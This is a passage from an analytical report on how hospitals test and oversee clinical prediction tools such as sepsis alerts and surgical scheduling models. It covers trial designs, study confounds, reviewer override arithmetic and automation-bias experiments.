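| NEWS2 | Points system | 0.831 |
| NEWS | Points system | 0.829 |
| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 |
| Modified Early Warning Score | Points system | 0.757 |

eCARTv5's advantage is easier to appreciate in numbers of patients. At the moderate-risk threshold, it found 66 fewer deteriorations than NEWS but flagged 41,540 fewer patients, or about 11% of all the stays in the study. At the high-risk threshold, it found 1,473 more deteriorations than NEWS while flagging 4,809 fewer patients.

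The comparison was not fully independent, because four of its nine authors, including Dana Edelson and Matthew Churpek, also developed eCARTv5. The Epic result is consistent with other research, including the pooled 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, although that figure includes the Yale data. A hospital considering eCARTv5 would still benefit from a comparison by a team that did not help build it.

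Reported warning times also depend on how missed cases are counted. The Yale researchers recorded zero hours of warning for each deterioration that a score never flagged, which lowers the median for scores that miss many patients. Wong and colleagues included only correct alerts. A supplier that left out missed cases could therefore advertise a long warning time for a tool that finds few patients.

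Sepsis Watch, a machine learning model from Duke Health in North Carolina, has also been tested outside the hospitals that built it. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in a community healthcare setting, where patients may differ from those at a university hospital. Wong and colleagues cite this work when they say that the second Epic model's accuracy is generally lower than published results for Sepsis Watch and similar models. But those results come from different patients, so they don't show which model would do better at a particular hospital. A hospital could find out by running both in a silent trial on its own patients, with the same definition of sepsis and the same prediction window.

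## Testing whether the tool improves care

An accurate model may still not help patients. Schedulers may ignore its estimates, or a nurse who gets an early warning may have no doctor free to call. A hospital can check for this in stages by running a silent trial, then letting a few teams use the tool, then comparing patients treated with and without it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing heart drugs, recommends the same order. Each stage costs more and exposes more patients to the tool than the one before, so the hospital should decide in advance what results would lead it to stop testing.

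### Silent trials

A silent trial shows whether data reach the model in time, how often inputs are missing, and whether the model is as accurate on the hospital's current patients as it was on old records. In *The silent trial*, the AUROC of a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50 when its developers ran it silently on new patients. They traced the drop to differences in the patients' ages and in which kidney was affected, and to a new image format. After they corrected for these, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

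A trial has to run longer when the event being predicted is rarer. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, a hospital needs roughly 92 patients who had the event. If it admits 1,000 patients a month and 2% develop sepsis, reaching that number takes between four and five months. A trial of a model that predicts the length of operations can be much shorter, because every operation has a length to compare with the prediction.

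An approver can learn very little from hearing only that a tool had a silent trial. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025, and no formal guidelines for running one. Nearly all the studies reported AUROC or similar measures. Far fewer checked the outputs against the patients' actual clinical condition at the time, and few discussed how staff would use the tool. An approver should ask who reviewed the patients' notes and how many they reviewed.

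Staff may also find the hidden predictions. Some schedulers at Duke Health started using the predictions of its case-length model while it was running silently from May to July 2022. Predictions in a silent trial should be stored where schedulers and clinicians can't access them.

A silent sepsis model also raises an ethical problem, because it may flag a patient whom staff have missed, and staff won't see the flag. *Transforming sepsis management* discusses how this complicates consent and equipoise, the real uncertainty about which option is better that makes a trial acceptable. Hospitals usually defend running the model silently on the grounds that nobody yet knows whether its flags are right for their patients. That defence weakens as results come in, so the trial needs an end date and someone with the authority to end it sooner.

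The hospital should drop the tool at this stage if it is no more accurate than the existing score or estimate, if the data arrive too late for anyone to act, or if it performs poorly for a group of patients the hospital can't exclude. A good result justifies live use by a few teams, but not a full rollout, because nobody has yet acted on the tool's outputs.

### Limited live use

In limited live use, one or two wards or clinics use the tool while someone watches closely. The hospital can find out whether staff understand the output, how often they override it, whether they accept wrong outputs too readily, and what other work they put aside. For example, Laverty and colleagues found in their no-show pilot that many of the planned reminder calls never happened.

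A pilot is almost always too small to show whether patients do better. Suppose 2% of patients die and the tool would reduce that to 1.7%. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chance is therefore a likely explanation for fewer deaths in a two-ward pilot, and finding no extra deaths is weak evidence that the tool is safe.

A hospital could reasonably stop testing here and expand its use of low-risk tools, such as those for reminder calls or for suggesting case lengths that a scheduler can change, as long as waits, overtime and cancellations have not got worse. A tool that decides who gets urgent attention, or replaces an existing warning score, needs a controlled comparison. If staff ignore most of a tool's outputs, the hospital should fix that or withdraw the tool before it pays for a trial.

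### The Sloan Kettering trial

Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York tested a model that predicts how long operations take in a randomised trial in spring 2018. Strömblad, Baxter-King and colleagues (2021) report results for 683 patients having colorectal or gynaecological surgery in *Effect of a predictive model on planned surgical duration accuracy*. According to a copy of the trial registration on the website Syfrah, the scheduling office handled the control group as usual, by checking whether a default length looked far too short or too long. For the other group, the model calculated a new length at 3 a.m. The researchers randomised separately for each surgeon at each campus, so that one slow surgeon's patients would not end up mostly in one group.

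The mean absolute error was 49.5 minutes with the model and 59.3 without it. With the model, patients whose operation followed another one waited an average of 16.3 minutes past their planned start, compared with 49.4 in the control group. Waits fell much more in colorectal surgery (from 70.2 minutes to 7.8) than in gynaecology (from 36.9 to 20.2). Patients also spent 25 fewer minutes in the building before surgery. Surgeons did not wait longer, since the time between cases was 69.1 minutes with the model and 70.6 without it.

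A 10-minute gain in accuracy saved 33 minutes of waiting, probably because the usual estimates were too short on average. Physician's Weekly's *Machine Learning Tool May Streamline OR Scheduling* quotes the researchers as saying the model reduced both the absolute error and the skew towards underestimates. As the earlier arithmetic on delay showed, a steady underestimate adds up from case to case while hardly changing the mean absolute error. A hospital whose estimates are already right on average should therefore expect a smaller reduction in waiting.

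The trial assigned individual cases, so one day's list could contain both kinds of estimate. The results therefore don't show what happens when every estimate on a list comes from the model. The main outcome was accuracy, and according to a commentary quoted by Physician's Weekly, the researchers did not report patients' own ratings of their experience.

### The regression trial

An earlier trial used a simpler model and randomised whole days. *A statistical model-driven surgical case scheduling system improves multiple measures* (2019) reports on 207 operating days in a single surgical suite. On some days, staff scheduled cases using the average length of similar cases over the previous four years. On the others, they used a regression model that combined details of the operation and the patient.

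Predictions of when the day would end were off by an average of 7.2 minutes with the regression model and 30.8 minutes with the historical average. Staff scheduled 379 cases with the model, about 6% more than the 356 they scheduled without it. They also scored better on two parts of a burnout questionnaire in the weeks when they used the model.

This trial checked for harm by counting patients who, within 30 days, died or had a serious problem such as a heart attack, a wound infection or another operation. These were 2.2% of the regression group (roughly 8 patients) and 3.2% of the other group (roughly 11), far too few to tell whether the scheduling method made any difference.

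### Duke's live deployment

Duke's deployment was much larger than either trial but had no control group. *Development, deployment, and implementation of a machine learning surgical case length prediction* (Zaribafzadeh, Webster and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that uses only what staff know when they book a case, which may be months before surgery. The prediction appears in the EHR by 7 a.m. the day after booking. From August 2022, managers told schedulers to use the prediction, though schedulers could still change it.

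Before the model was introduced, schedulers' estimates were within 20% of the actual length for 44% of cases, and they were too short far more often than too long. Over 33,815 cases from August to December 2022, the model's estimates were within 20% for 5.9 percentage points more cases than the schedulers' estimates were, and too short for 11.2 points fewer. The schedulers also improved, with 3.4 points more of their estimates within 20% than in the first four months of the year. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that some of this improvement may have come from a separate effort to make surgeons enter procedure codes more carefully.

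On records from January to April 2022, before any scheduler saw the model's predictions, scheduling with them would have led to 485 fewer hours of overtime in inpatient rooms and 53 fewer in outpatient rooms than scheduling with the schedulers' own estimates. In live use, the differences were 5 and 26 hours. By then schedulers were copying many of the model's predictions, which made the two sets of estimates similar and probably explains much of the drop. Neither comparison shows how many hours of overtime staff worked before and after live use began.

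Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries*, a press release, says the model could save about $79,000 in overtime over four months. That estimate uses the 538 hours from the old records and assumes two staff per case, each at $73 an hour. The same calculation with the live figures gives about $4,500 over five months.

Room use hardly changed, falling by 0.36% in outpatient rooms and 0.18% in inpatient ones. Zaribafzadeh and colleagues partly credit the model with keeping room use steady during a severe nursing shortage. They may be right, but there is no way to check without a comparison to similar rooms that did not use the model.

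| Outcome | Sloan Kettering trial | Regression trial | Duke deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Error of 49.5 minutes per case, against 59.3 | Error of 7.2 minutes for the end of the day, against 30.8 | 5.9 points more cases within 20% than schedulers |
| Patients' wait past planned start | 16.3 minutes, against 49.4 | – | – |
| Time between cases | 69.1 minutes, against 70.6 | – | – |
| Number of cases | – | 379, against 356 | 2.14 more inpatient and 1.24 fewer outpatient cases a day |
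| Deaths and complications | – | 2.2%, against 3.2% | – |
| Cancellations | – | – | – |

A dash means the outcome is not among the study's main results. The dashes for cancellations matter most, because longer estimates leave less room on each list. If an operation moves to another week, the minutes measured on the day of surgery do not include the patient's extra wait. None of the three studies reports how long patients fasted or whether waits differed between patient groups.

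### Whether smaller errors mean more operations

Hospitals often buy these models hoping to do more operations. Dexter and colleagues argue in *Percentages of Surgical Procedure Combinations That Were Performed Just Once or Twice* that smaller prediction errors alone do not increase the number of operations. They cite a systematic review of studies comparing machine learning with traditional estimates, and none of the studies measured productivity. They also cite a simulation in which halving the mean absolute error, with nothing else changed, reduced the number of cases per room per day by 1.0%.

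A more accurate model can reduce the number of operations a room completes, because underestimates sometimes let a case fit. Suppose a room has 150 minutes left in the day and the next patient's operation will take 170. If the estimate is 145 minutes, schedulers add the operation to the list and the staff finish 20 minutes late. If the estimate is accurate, they move the operation to another day and the room closes early. The accurate model is better for staff, but the room completes one fewer operation that day.

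Wang and Dexter (2022), in *More accurate, unbiased predictions of operating room times increase labor productivity*, used a simulation to show that a hospital should expect almost no change in productivity from better predictions unless it also schedules more of each shift. More reliable estimates let it do this safely. Scheduling cases into 11.5 hours instead of 10.5 raises productivity by about 6%, while staff keep their 12-hour shifts and have less than a 10% risk of working late. The gain is about 4% where managers already reorder cases well.

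Dexter and colleagues also warn against choosing a model purely for its low error. A good manager puts the fastest anaesthetists in rooms likely to run late and trainees in rooms with time to spare. This makes case lengths more variable, so the measured error rises even though the day runs better.

The regression trial may not be a real counterexample, even though staff scheduled 6% more cases with no reported change in hours. Its 7.2-minute error for a whole day's list is suspiciously small, since single operations at other hospitals miss their predictions by 30 minutes or more on average. The figure is probably an average signed error, in which overestimates and underestimates cancel out. If so, the historical averages were off by about half an hour in one direction, and the model mostly removed that bias. Wang and Dexter agree that removing bias raises productivity, but point out that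 doing so requires only arithmetic.

The same explanation fits the Sloan Kettering result, and Dexter and colleagues would predict Duke's flat room use. On this evidence, a hospital whose estimates tend to be too short can expect patients to wait less, but it should not budget for extra operations. A better trial would compare the model with estimates already corrected for bias, which Jiao and Kannampallil did in their silent trial but none of the three studies did.

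### Randomised trials of sepsis and deterioration alerts

More researchers have tested alerts than scheduling models, but few of their studies are large and randomised. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine studies of tools in live use, five of them for sepsis or deterioration. Staff consistently acted faster or more thoroughly with the tools, for example by giving antibiotics sooner. Four of the studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomised.

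The most striking randomised result comes from a trial that analysed only 142 patients. Shimabukuro and colleagues compared a machine learning sepsis alert, phoned to the nurse in charge, with an existing rule-based detector in two intensive care units. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that the in-hospital death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower with the new alert and that patients went home almost three days sooner. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference in mortality was about nine deaths.

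Tarabichi and colleagues randomised 598 emergency patients with sepsis at one US hospital. In the alert group, the software also notified a pharmacist. These patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the other group.

Other results are null or hard to generalise. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, describe a trial called CoMET in which a screen showed staff each patient's predicted risk without prompting them to act, and patients did no better. In another trial, CONCERN, a warning system based on nurses' record-keeping significantly reduced deaths, but the researchers tested it largely in the environment where they had developed it. Kim and colleagues also cite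 a Cochrane review, which found that conventional warning scores and rapid response teams may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths in hospital.

Alerts are hard to randomise patient by patient, because a nurse who learns from one patient's alert may treat the next patient differently. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the tool, and the sites switch to it one after another in random order. During the rollout, some sites have the tool and others don't, so researchers can separate its effect from changes that happen everywhere, such as a bad winter. Scott and colleagues used this design to test a septic shock alert in four children's emergency departments. The software ran at each site without showing alerts to staff until that site's turn came, and this silent period served as the control.

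Kim and colleagues' trial, VITAL-MD, uses this design at four South Korean hospitals. It tests DeepCARS, which predicts cardiac arrest within 24 hours from four vital signs. An earlier non-randomised study linked the software to 35% fewer deaths in hospital. VITAL-MD ran from April 2025 to March 2026, and its results are due in 2027. The main outcome is cardiac arrest on a general ward among patients whose score crosses the alert threshold at least once.

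The researchers set each hospital's threshold to produce about as many alerts as the old system. This is a good choice because any benefit would then have to come from better alerts rather than more of them. No one has to respond to an alert in any particular way.

The trial has weaknesses too. Some of its authors work for VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS. The researchers planned for 7,002 patients above the threshold, out of about 72,700 admissions, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a 40% reduction in cardiac arrests, from 6.7% to about 4%. The trial could easily miss a smaller but still worthwhile reduction of 15%, so a null result in 2027 would not prove the software useless. With only four hospitals, a staffing crisis at one of them could also distort the result. This risk is realistic because two of the six hospitals first considered had shut their rapid response teams for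 lack of money.

### Comparing patients just above and below the threshold

A regression discontinuity design estimates the effect of an alert by comparing patients just above the alert threshold with patients just below it. If a tool raises an alert at a score of 65, patients whose scores peak at 64 are almost as ill as those who reach 65, but they don't get the alert. A difference in outcomes between the two groups is therefore likely to come from the alert and how staff responded to it.

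Gallo and colleagues used this method to study the Epic Deterioration Index in four medical units at a US hospital system, where an alert led the nurse and doctor to meet and discuss the patient. Kosmidis and colleagues report that the study covered 9,938 patients, but only 963 were close enough to the threshold for the main comparison.

A hospital can do this analysis with its own records and without withholding any alerts. But the result applies only to patients with scores near the threshold. Patients with very high scores may benefit less from alerts because staff already know they are ill, or more because they are at greater risk. The comparison fails if something else changes at the same score, such as a rule that moves patients to a ward with more nurses.

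### Before-and-after studies

The weakest common study design compares outcomes before and after a hospital starts using a tool. Many other things also change over that time, including the season, staffing and the mix of patients, so a good study also follows wards or hospitals without the tool. If deaths fall from 3.0% to 2.5% on wards with alerts and from 3.0% to 2.7% on similar wards without them, the alerts account for at most 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage point fall. Verma and colleagues made this kind of comparison for CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert at a Canadian hospital, using subspecialty wards that did not have it.

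The strongest result of this kind comes from 19 US hospitals that introduced a deterioration model one after another, though not in random order. Escobar and colleagues compared patients who triggered an alert with similar patients at hospitals that did not yet have the system. Taj and colleagues report that the adjusted risk of death within 30 days was 16% lower with the system, or 3 deaths avoided per 1,000 eligible patients.

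A 2026 study of Epic's sepsis model had no such comparison group. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* covers 86,884 hospital stays from the 15 months before one health system showed the scores to clinicians and 14,254 from the 4 months after. The researchers trained models on the earlier stays to predict what would have happened later without the tool. The models predicted that 1.82% of the later patients would die, and 1.21% did. Long stays and antibiotic use were also below the predicted levels.

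These results are encouraging but probably overstate the tool's benefit. A one-third fall in deaths among all inpatients would be remarkable for an alert about one condition. Recorded sepsis also fell, and although earlier treatment might stop some infections from becoming sepsis, a healthier mix of patients would produce the same pattern. The live period ended on 26 December, so it missed most of the winter, while the earlier period included a full winter. The prediction models can adjust for patients' recorded characteristics, but not for a new staffing policy or a change in how clinicians record illness. Anyone relying on the study should also check how it handled patients who were still in hospital when it ended, because leaving them out would remove some of the longest stays and latest deaths.

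### Why answered and unanswered alerts are not comparable

Some studies compare patients by whether staff answered their alerts promptly. Adams and colleagues did this at five US hospitals for TREWS, a sepsis alert that prompts a clinician to confirm it. The software monitored 590,736 patients, and the analysis covered 6,877 with sepsis.

But staff don't answer alerts at random. They are quicker to confirm sepsis in a patient with obvious signs than in one whose illness is confusing, and confusing cases may be more likely to end badly regardless of the software. A busy ward may also be slow at everything, including answering alerts.

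An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose an alert that has no effect fires for 1,000 patients. Half have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and the other half have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Staff promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases and 20% of the confusing ones.

| | Obvious cases | Confusing cases | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptly confirmed | 400 | 100 | 40 + 20 = 60 | 12% |
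| Not promptly confirmed | 100 | 400 | 10 + 80 = 90 | 18% |

A useless alert appears to cut deaths by a third. Researchers can adjust for recorded differences such as age and blood pressure, but the EHR doesn't record whether a case was confusing. Taj and colleagues therefore treat the TREWS result as an association. A sound comparison includes every patient for whom an alert fired or would have fired, whether or not anyone answered it.

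Hospitals make the same mistake in their own reports. If a manager finds that patients do better when nurses answer within an hour, it doesn't follow that pushing nurses to answer faster would save lives.

### Why a result may not transfer

A trial tests the model, the decision rule and the staff response together. Kosmidis and colleagues make this point about all ten machine learning tools they reviewed in live use. At Escobar's 19 hospitals, for example, nurses at a remote centre reviewed the hourly scores. The study didn't test sending the model's alerts straight to busy ward nurses. CoMET's screen left staff to notice the risk and decide what to do. That may be why it failed, but the trial can't show whether the same predictions would have helped if someone had been responsible for acting on them.

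How many lives the tool saves depends partly on how often staff act on its alerts. Suppose 100 patients are going to deteriorate, the model flags 60 of them early enough to matter, staff act on 70% of those alerts, and acting early saves 5% of the patients treated. About two people survive who would otherwise have died (60 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 2.1). If the model is equally accurate but staff act on only 20% of the alerts, the figure falls to 0.6.

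The tool's benefit also depends on the quality of existing care. If nurses at a well-staffed hospital would have spotted 50 of those 60 patients anyway, the tool can help only the other 10. Scheduling results are just as hard to apply to other hospitals, because a hospital with accurate estimates and flexible rooms has less waiting to remove than Sloan Kettering had.

Before relying on a trial run elsewhere, a hospital should find out who received the tool's output, what they had to do with it, how many staff that took and what the tool replaced. If the hospital already plans to introduce the tool ward by ward, it can randomize the order, which turns the rollout into a small stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost.

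## Deciding what people check and when they can override

Hospitals rely on staff to catch a tool's mistakes, but staff can also introduce mistakes by changing correct outputs. Whether review helps depends on who does it, how many outputs they have to check, and whether they have information that isn't in the model's data.

### What a reviewer needs

To correct a tool, a reviewer needs time to look at the output, authority to change it, information the model lacks, and feedback on how past overrides turned out. Without extra information, the reviewer is only making a second guess from the same facts. Reviewers can also repeat the same bad override for years if they never learn how it turned out.

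A scheduler who books operations can usually change a predicted length in seconds. The scheduler's main limitation is information, since most of what they know about an unusual case comes from the surgeon's office. Feedback would be easy to provide because the EHR already records the actual length of every operation. Schedulers could see whether their changes help from a monthly list of changed bookings that shows the model's estimate, the booked time and the actual time.

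A charge nurse runs a ward or emergency department for a shift and can redirect staff, but often hasn't examined the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how this can lead to a dispute over treatment. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was listening to an ambulance crew's report on an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure when a sepsis alert appeared. The charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway, but he refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

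This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. If it is accurate, Hart had the necessary information but had to defer to a charge nurse who lacked it, and the patient was lucky that a doctor was within earshot. A hospital can fix this with a written rule that lets any nurse who has examined the patient pause the protocol and call a doctor.

Bed managers often lack time and information. At Mount Sinai Hospital in Toronto, a single coordinator manages inpatient bed assignments, and *Making Room*, by McFarland, Guidolin and colleagues, identifies gaps in communication and access to information as barriers to the work. *Developing and Evaluating an Automated Bed Assignment Algorithm in a Tertiary Hospital* (Oh, Ng and Zeng, 2023) reports that staff at Changi General Hospital in Singapore took three to five minutes to choose a bed by hand. At that rate, rechecking the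 software's assignments for 20 waiting patients would take 60 to 100 minutes. Feedback is also uneven, because wards complain when a patient is in an unsuitable bed, but no one tells bed managers when a recommendation they rejected would have worked.

A rapid-response nurse has the best information of the four because the job involves seeing the patient. These nurses assess patients all over the hospital who seem to be getting worse. In *Scientific American*, Ziad Obermeyer, who led the study of predicted healthcare costs, says the record leaves out details such as how patients walk and answer questions. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds pallor and small changes in mental state.

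Hospitals can record some of this knowledge as data. Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, had nurses on four wards rate their worry about each patient on a five-point scale at the start of every shift, and found that the rating predicted deterioration within 24 hours. A hospital that records worry this way gives the model some of the nurse's information and gives the nurse a written reason for an override.

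Rapid-response nurses are usually short of time. Elven Mitchell, who serves on a rapid-response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk.

### How review can add errors

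Suppose a model is wrong on 10 of every 100 outputs. A reviewer catches 40% of the errors, which removes 4, but also wrongly changes 5% of the 90 correct outputs, which adds 4.5. The hospital pays for 100 reviews and ends up with 10.5 errors instead of 10.

In general, if e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct outputs the reviewer spoils:

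error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Review reduces errors only when c ÷ w is greater than (1 − e) ÷ e, where c is the share of the model's errors that the reviewer catches, w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes, and e is the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the catch rate must be more than nine times the rate of wrong changes. A reviewer who wrongly changes 5% of correct outputs must therefore catch more than 45% of the errors, and one who catches 40% of the errors must wrongly change fewer than 4.4% of correct outputs.

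| Model's errors per 100 outputs | Errors caught (40%) | Correct outputs spoiled (5%) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 3.5 | 21.5 |

A reviewer who reduces errors with a poor model can add errors with a good one, so a hospital that upgrades its model should reconsider who reviews the outputs. Preventing wrong changes can also reduce errors more than catching more of the model's mistakes. If the model makes 10 errors per 100 outputs, raising the catch rate from 40% to 60% lowers the total to 8.5, while cutting wrong changes from 5% to 2% of correct outputs lowers it to 7.8.

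Some errors often do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. In the original example, review would still be worthwhile if the average error caught did at least an eighth more harm than the average error introduced. That is easy to believe if the reviewer catches missed sepsis but orders some unnecessary examinations, and harder to believe for operation lengths, where a wrong change in either direction wastes somebody's time.

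A hospital can measure c and w for operation lengths if it stores the predicted, booked and actual times and decides beforehand how large a miss counts as an error. Measuring them for alerts is harder, because when a patient stays well after treatment, the alert may have been false or the treatment may have worked.

### Experiments on automation bias

In most experiments on automation bias, clinicians review written cases and see advice that the researchers know is wrong. PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024) summarises the best-known one, which Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues published in JAMA in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right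 73.0% of the time. A standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with an image-based explanation.

A deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when the model came with explanations, which should have made the bias easier to spot. The difference could easily have been chance, although the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit from explanations. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the difficulty is that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating.

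The experiment closest to ward monitoring had a similar result. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to rate, from 0 to 10, their concern about ten historical patients. Depending on the condition, participants saw no AI output, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes.

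Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The most misleading predictions worsened it by over 100%. Presumably, participants became more worried about stable patients than about those heading for an emergency. The notes made little difference, even when they pointed to data that contradicted the prediction. The prediction was shown as a solid red bar, and a less prominent display might have done less damage.

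Training offers limited protection against following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. When researchers planted errors in the advice for three of the cases, scores fell by 14.0 percentage points. That average includes the three cases with sound advice, so the drop in the other three was probably larger.

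Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a much smaller effect in radiography, where wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified staff.

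A 2026 experiment appears to support showing people an AI's explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested 101 US radiologists on 20 cases each. The AI advice came from GPT-4, by then an old language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those with no AI, and the paper credits the reasoning with helping them spot errors.

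The figures for wrong advice don't really support that. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time when it came with little or no explanation. Much of the gain probably came because the step-by-step version of GPT-4 was right more often (80% of cases, compared with 75%) and radiologists were more willing to follow it when it was right. Ranked lists misled radiologists most often. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses and put a wrong one first, radiologists adopted it 63% to 80% of the time.

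All these experiments show people a wrong output, but a tool can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. *Deciding with the machine*, a nursing commentary, describes a new nurse who delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has not flagged it. Requiring staff to approve the system's outputs can't prevent this kind of error, because there is no output to approve.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians form their own view before they see the output, practise on deliberately wrong outputs, and pause when the output conflicts with what they see in the patient. None of the trials above tested these practices. Asking clinicians for their own estimate first also lets the hospital compare their accuracy with the model's.

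### How far these experiments apply to scheduling

The nursing experiment is a reasonable guide to how a ward nurse might react to a wrong risk score, but the diagnostic experiments are a weaker guide to scheduling because a written case contains the evidence that the advice is wrong, and a careful reader can find it. A scheduler who sees a prediction of 120 minutes may find no evidence in the record that the operation will take 200. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to outputs more when they are harder to verify, which suggests that schedulers would catch even fewer errors than the doctors did.

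On the other hand, a scheduler can learn how long an operation actually took within hours, whereas the participants in these trials had only a handful of cases and no consequences to learn from. Surgeons who want a fourth case on the list also have a reason to shorten the estimates for the first three, an incentive that diagnostic vignettes don't include. So the danger in scheduling may be too many overrides rather than too few.

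### What happened when staff overrode durations and beds

Few field studies have examined overrides in scheduling. The two most detailed involve simple averages rather than AI, and they reach opposite conclusions.

At three hospitals run by Baylor Scott & White in Texas, the EHR predicted each operation's length from the surgeon's previous similar cases, and surgeons or schedulers often changed the prediction. Mohamed Elsaqa and colleagues asked the surgeons to stop changing it, first in a virtual meeting and then by email. Wolters Kluwer's *Intervention with surgeons improves the accuracy of predicted operating room time* (2024) reports the results for 8,821 operations. The share with a changed time fell from 19.8% to 7.6%, and the share booked accurately rose from 41.7% to 47.9%. A booking counted as accurate if it was off by no more than 30 minutes for operations of at least 150 minutes,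 or 20% for shorter ones. The share of operations that ran longer than booked fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

Elsaqa and colleagues conclude that surgeons tend to underestimate the time they need. They are probably right, but the drop in overrides can't plausibly explain the whole improvement. Surgeons changed the EHR's estimates 12.2 percentage points less often, and accuracy rose by 6.2 points. For the first change to have caused all of the second, the EHR's estimates would have had to be accurate 51 points more often than the surgeons' on the cases that surgeons stopped changing. A gap that wide is unlikely, because less than half of all bookings were accurate. The study compared one winter with the following spring and summer, and chance or a different mix of cases may have contributed.

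The Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven planned heart and lung operations using the surgeon's average operating time for the last ten patients, and surgeons could correct that figure for the individual patient. Nikolova-Simons, Keldermann and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive analytics for cardio-thoracic surgery duration*, found that surgeons corrected 43% of the estimates for planned operations. The corrections reduced the share of operations that overran by more than 20 minutes from 47% to 37%. For urgent operations, surgeons corrected 19% of estimates, and the share fell only from 61% to 60%.

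Adding time to every case would also reduce overruns, so the Dutch result doesn't prove that the surgeons knew which patients would take longer. But an average of ten past cases includes nothing about the next patient, so the surgeons had plenty of information to add. The researchers, some of them from the technology company Philips, then built models that included the number of procedures, the patient's general health and the type of bed needed afterwards. Their best model cut overruns among planned operations to 28%. Once a model includes the facts behind a surgeon's usual corrections, fewer of those corrections will be useful. A hospital that moves from averages to machine learning should therefore not assume that its surgeons will remain as successful at correcting the estimates.

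Duke's deployment comes closest to testing overrides of a real machine learning model. In live use, the model was more accurate than schedulers who were free to change its predictions, so when the two differed, the model's prediction was usually better. Not every difference was necessarily a deliberate override, because busy schedulers may not have returned to a booking after the prediction appeared. DOTmed reports that schedulers underestimated 4.3% fewer cases with the model's help.

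It is worth recording whether each override lengthens or shortens a booking. In *CPT to RVU conversion improves model performance*, schedulers booked 49.3% of cases more than 20% too short and only 6.6% too long. A hospital with a similar pattern could let staff lengthen a booking without giving a reason but require one for shortening it.

The evidence on bed assignments is thinner still. Changi's software follows fixed rules instead of predicting anything, and staff approve or reject each recommendation. Of the ten experienced users surveyed, up to nine said the recommendations met the hospital's requirements, and all ten said they always ran the software before trying to assign a bed by hand. These answers show that the staff like the software, but not how often they reject a recommendation or whether they are right to.

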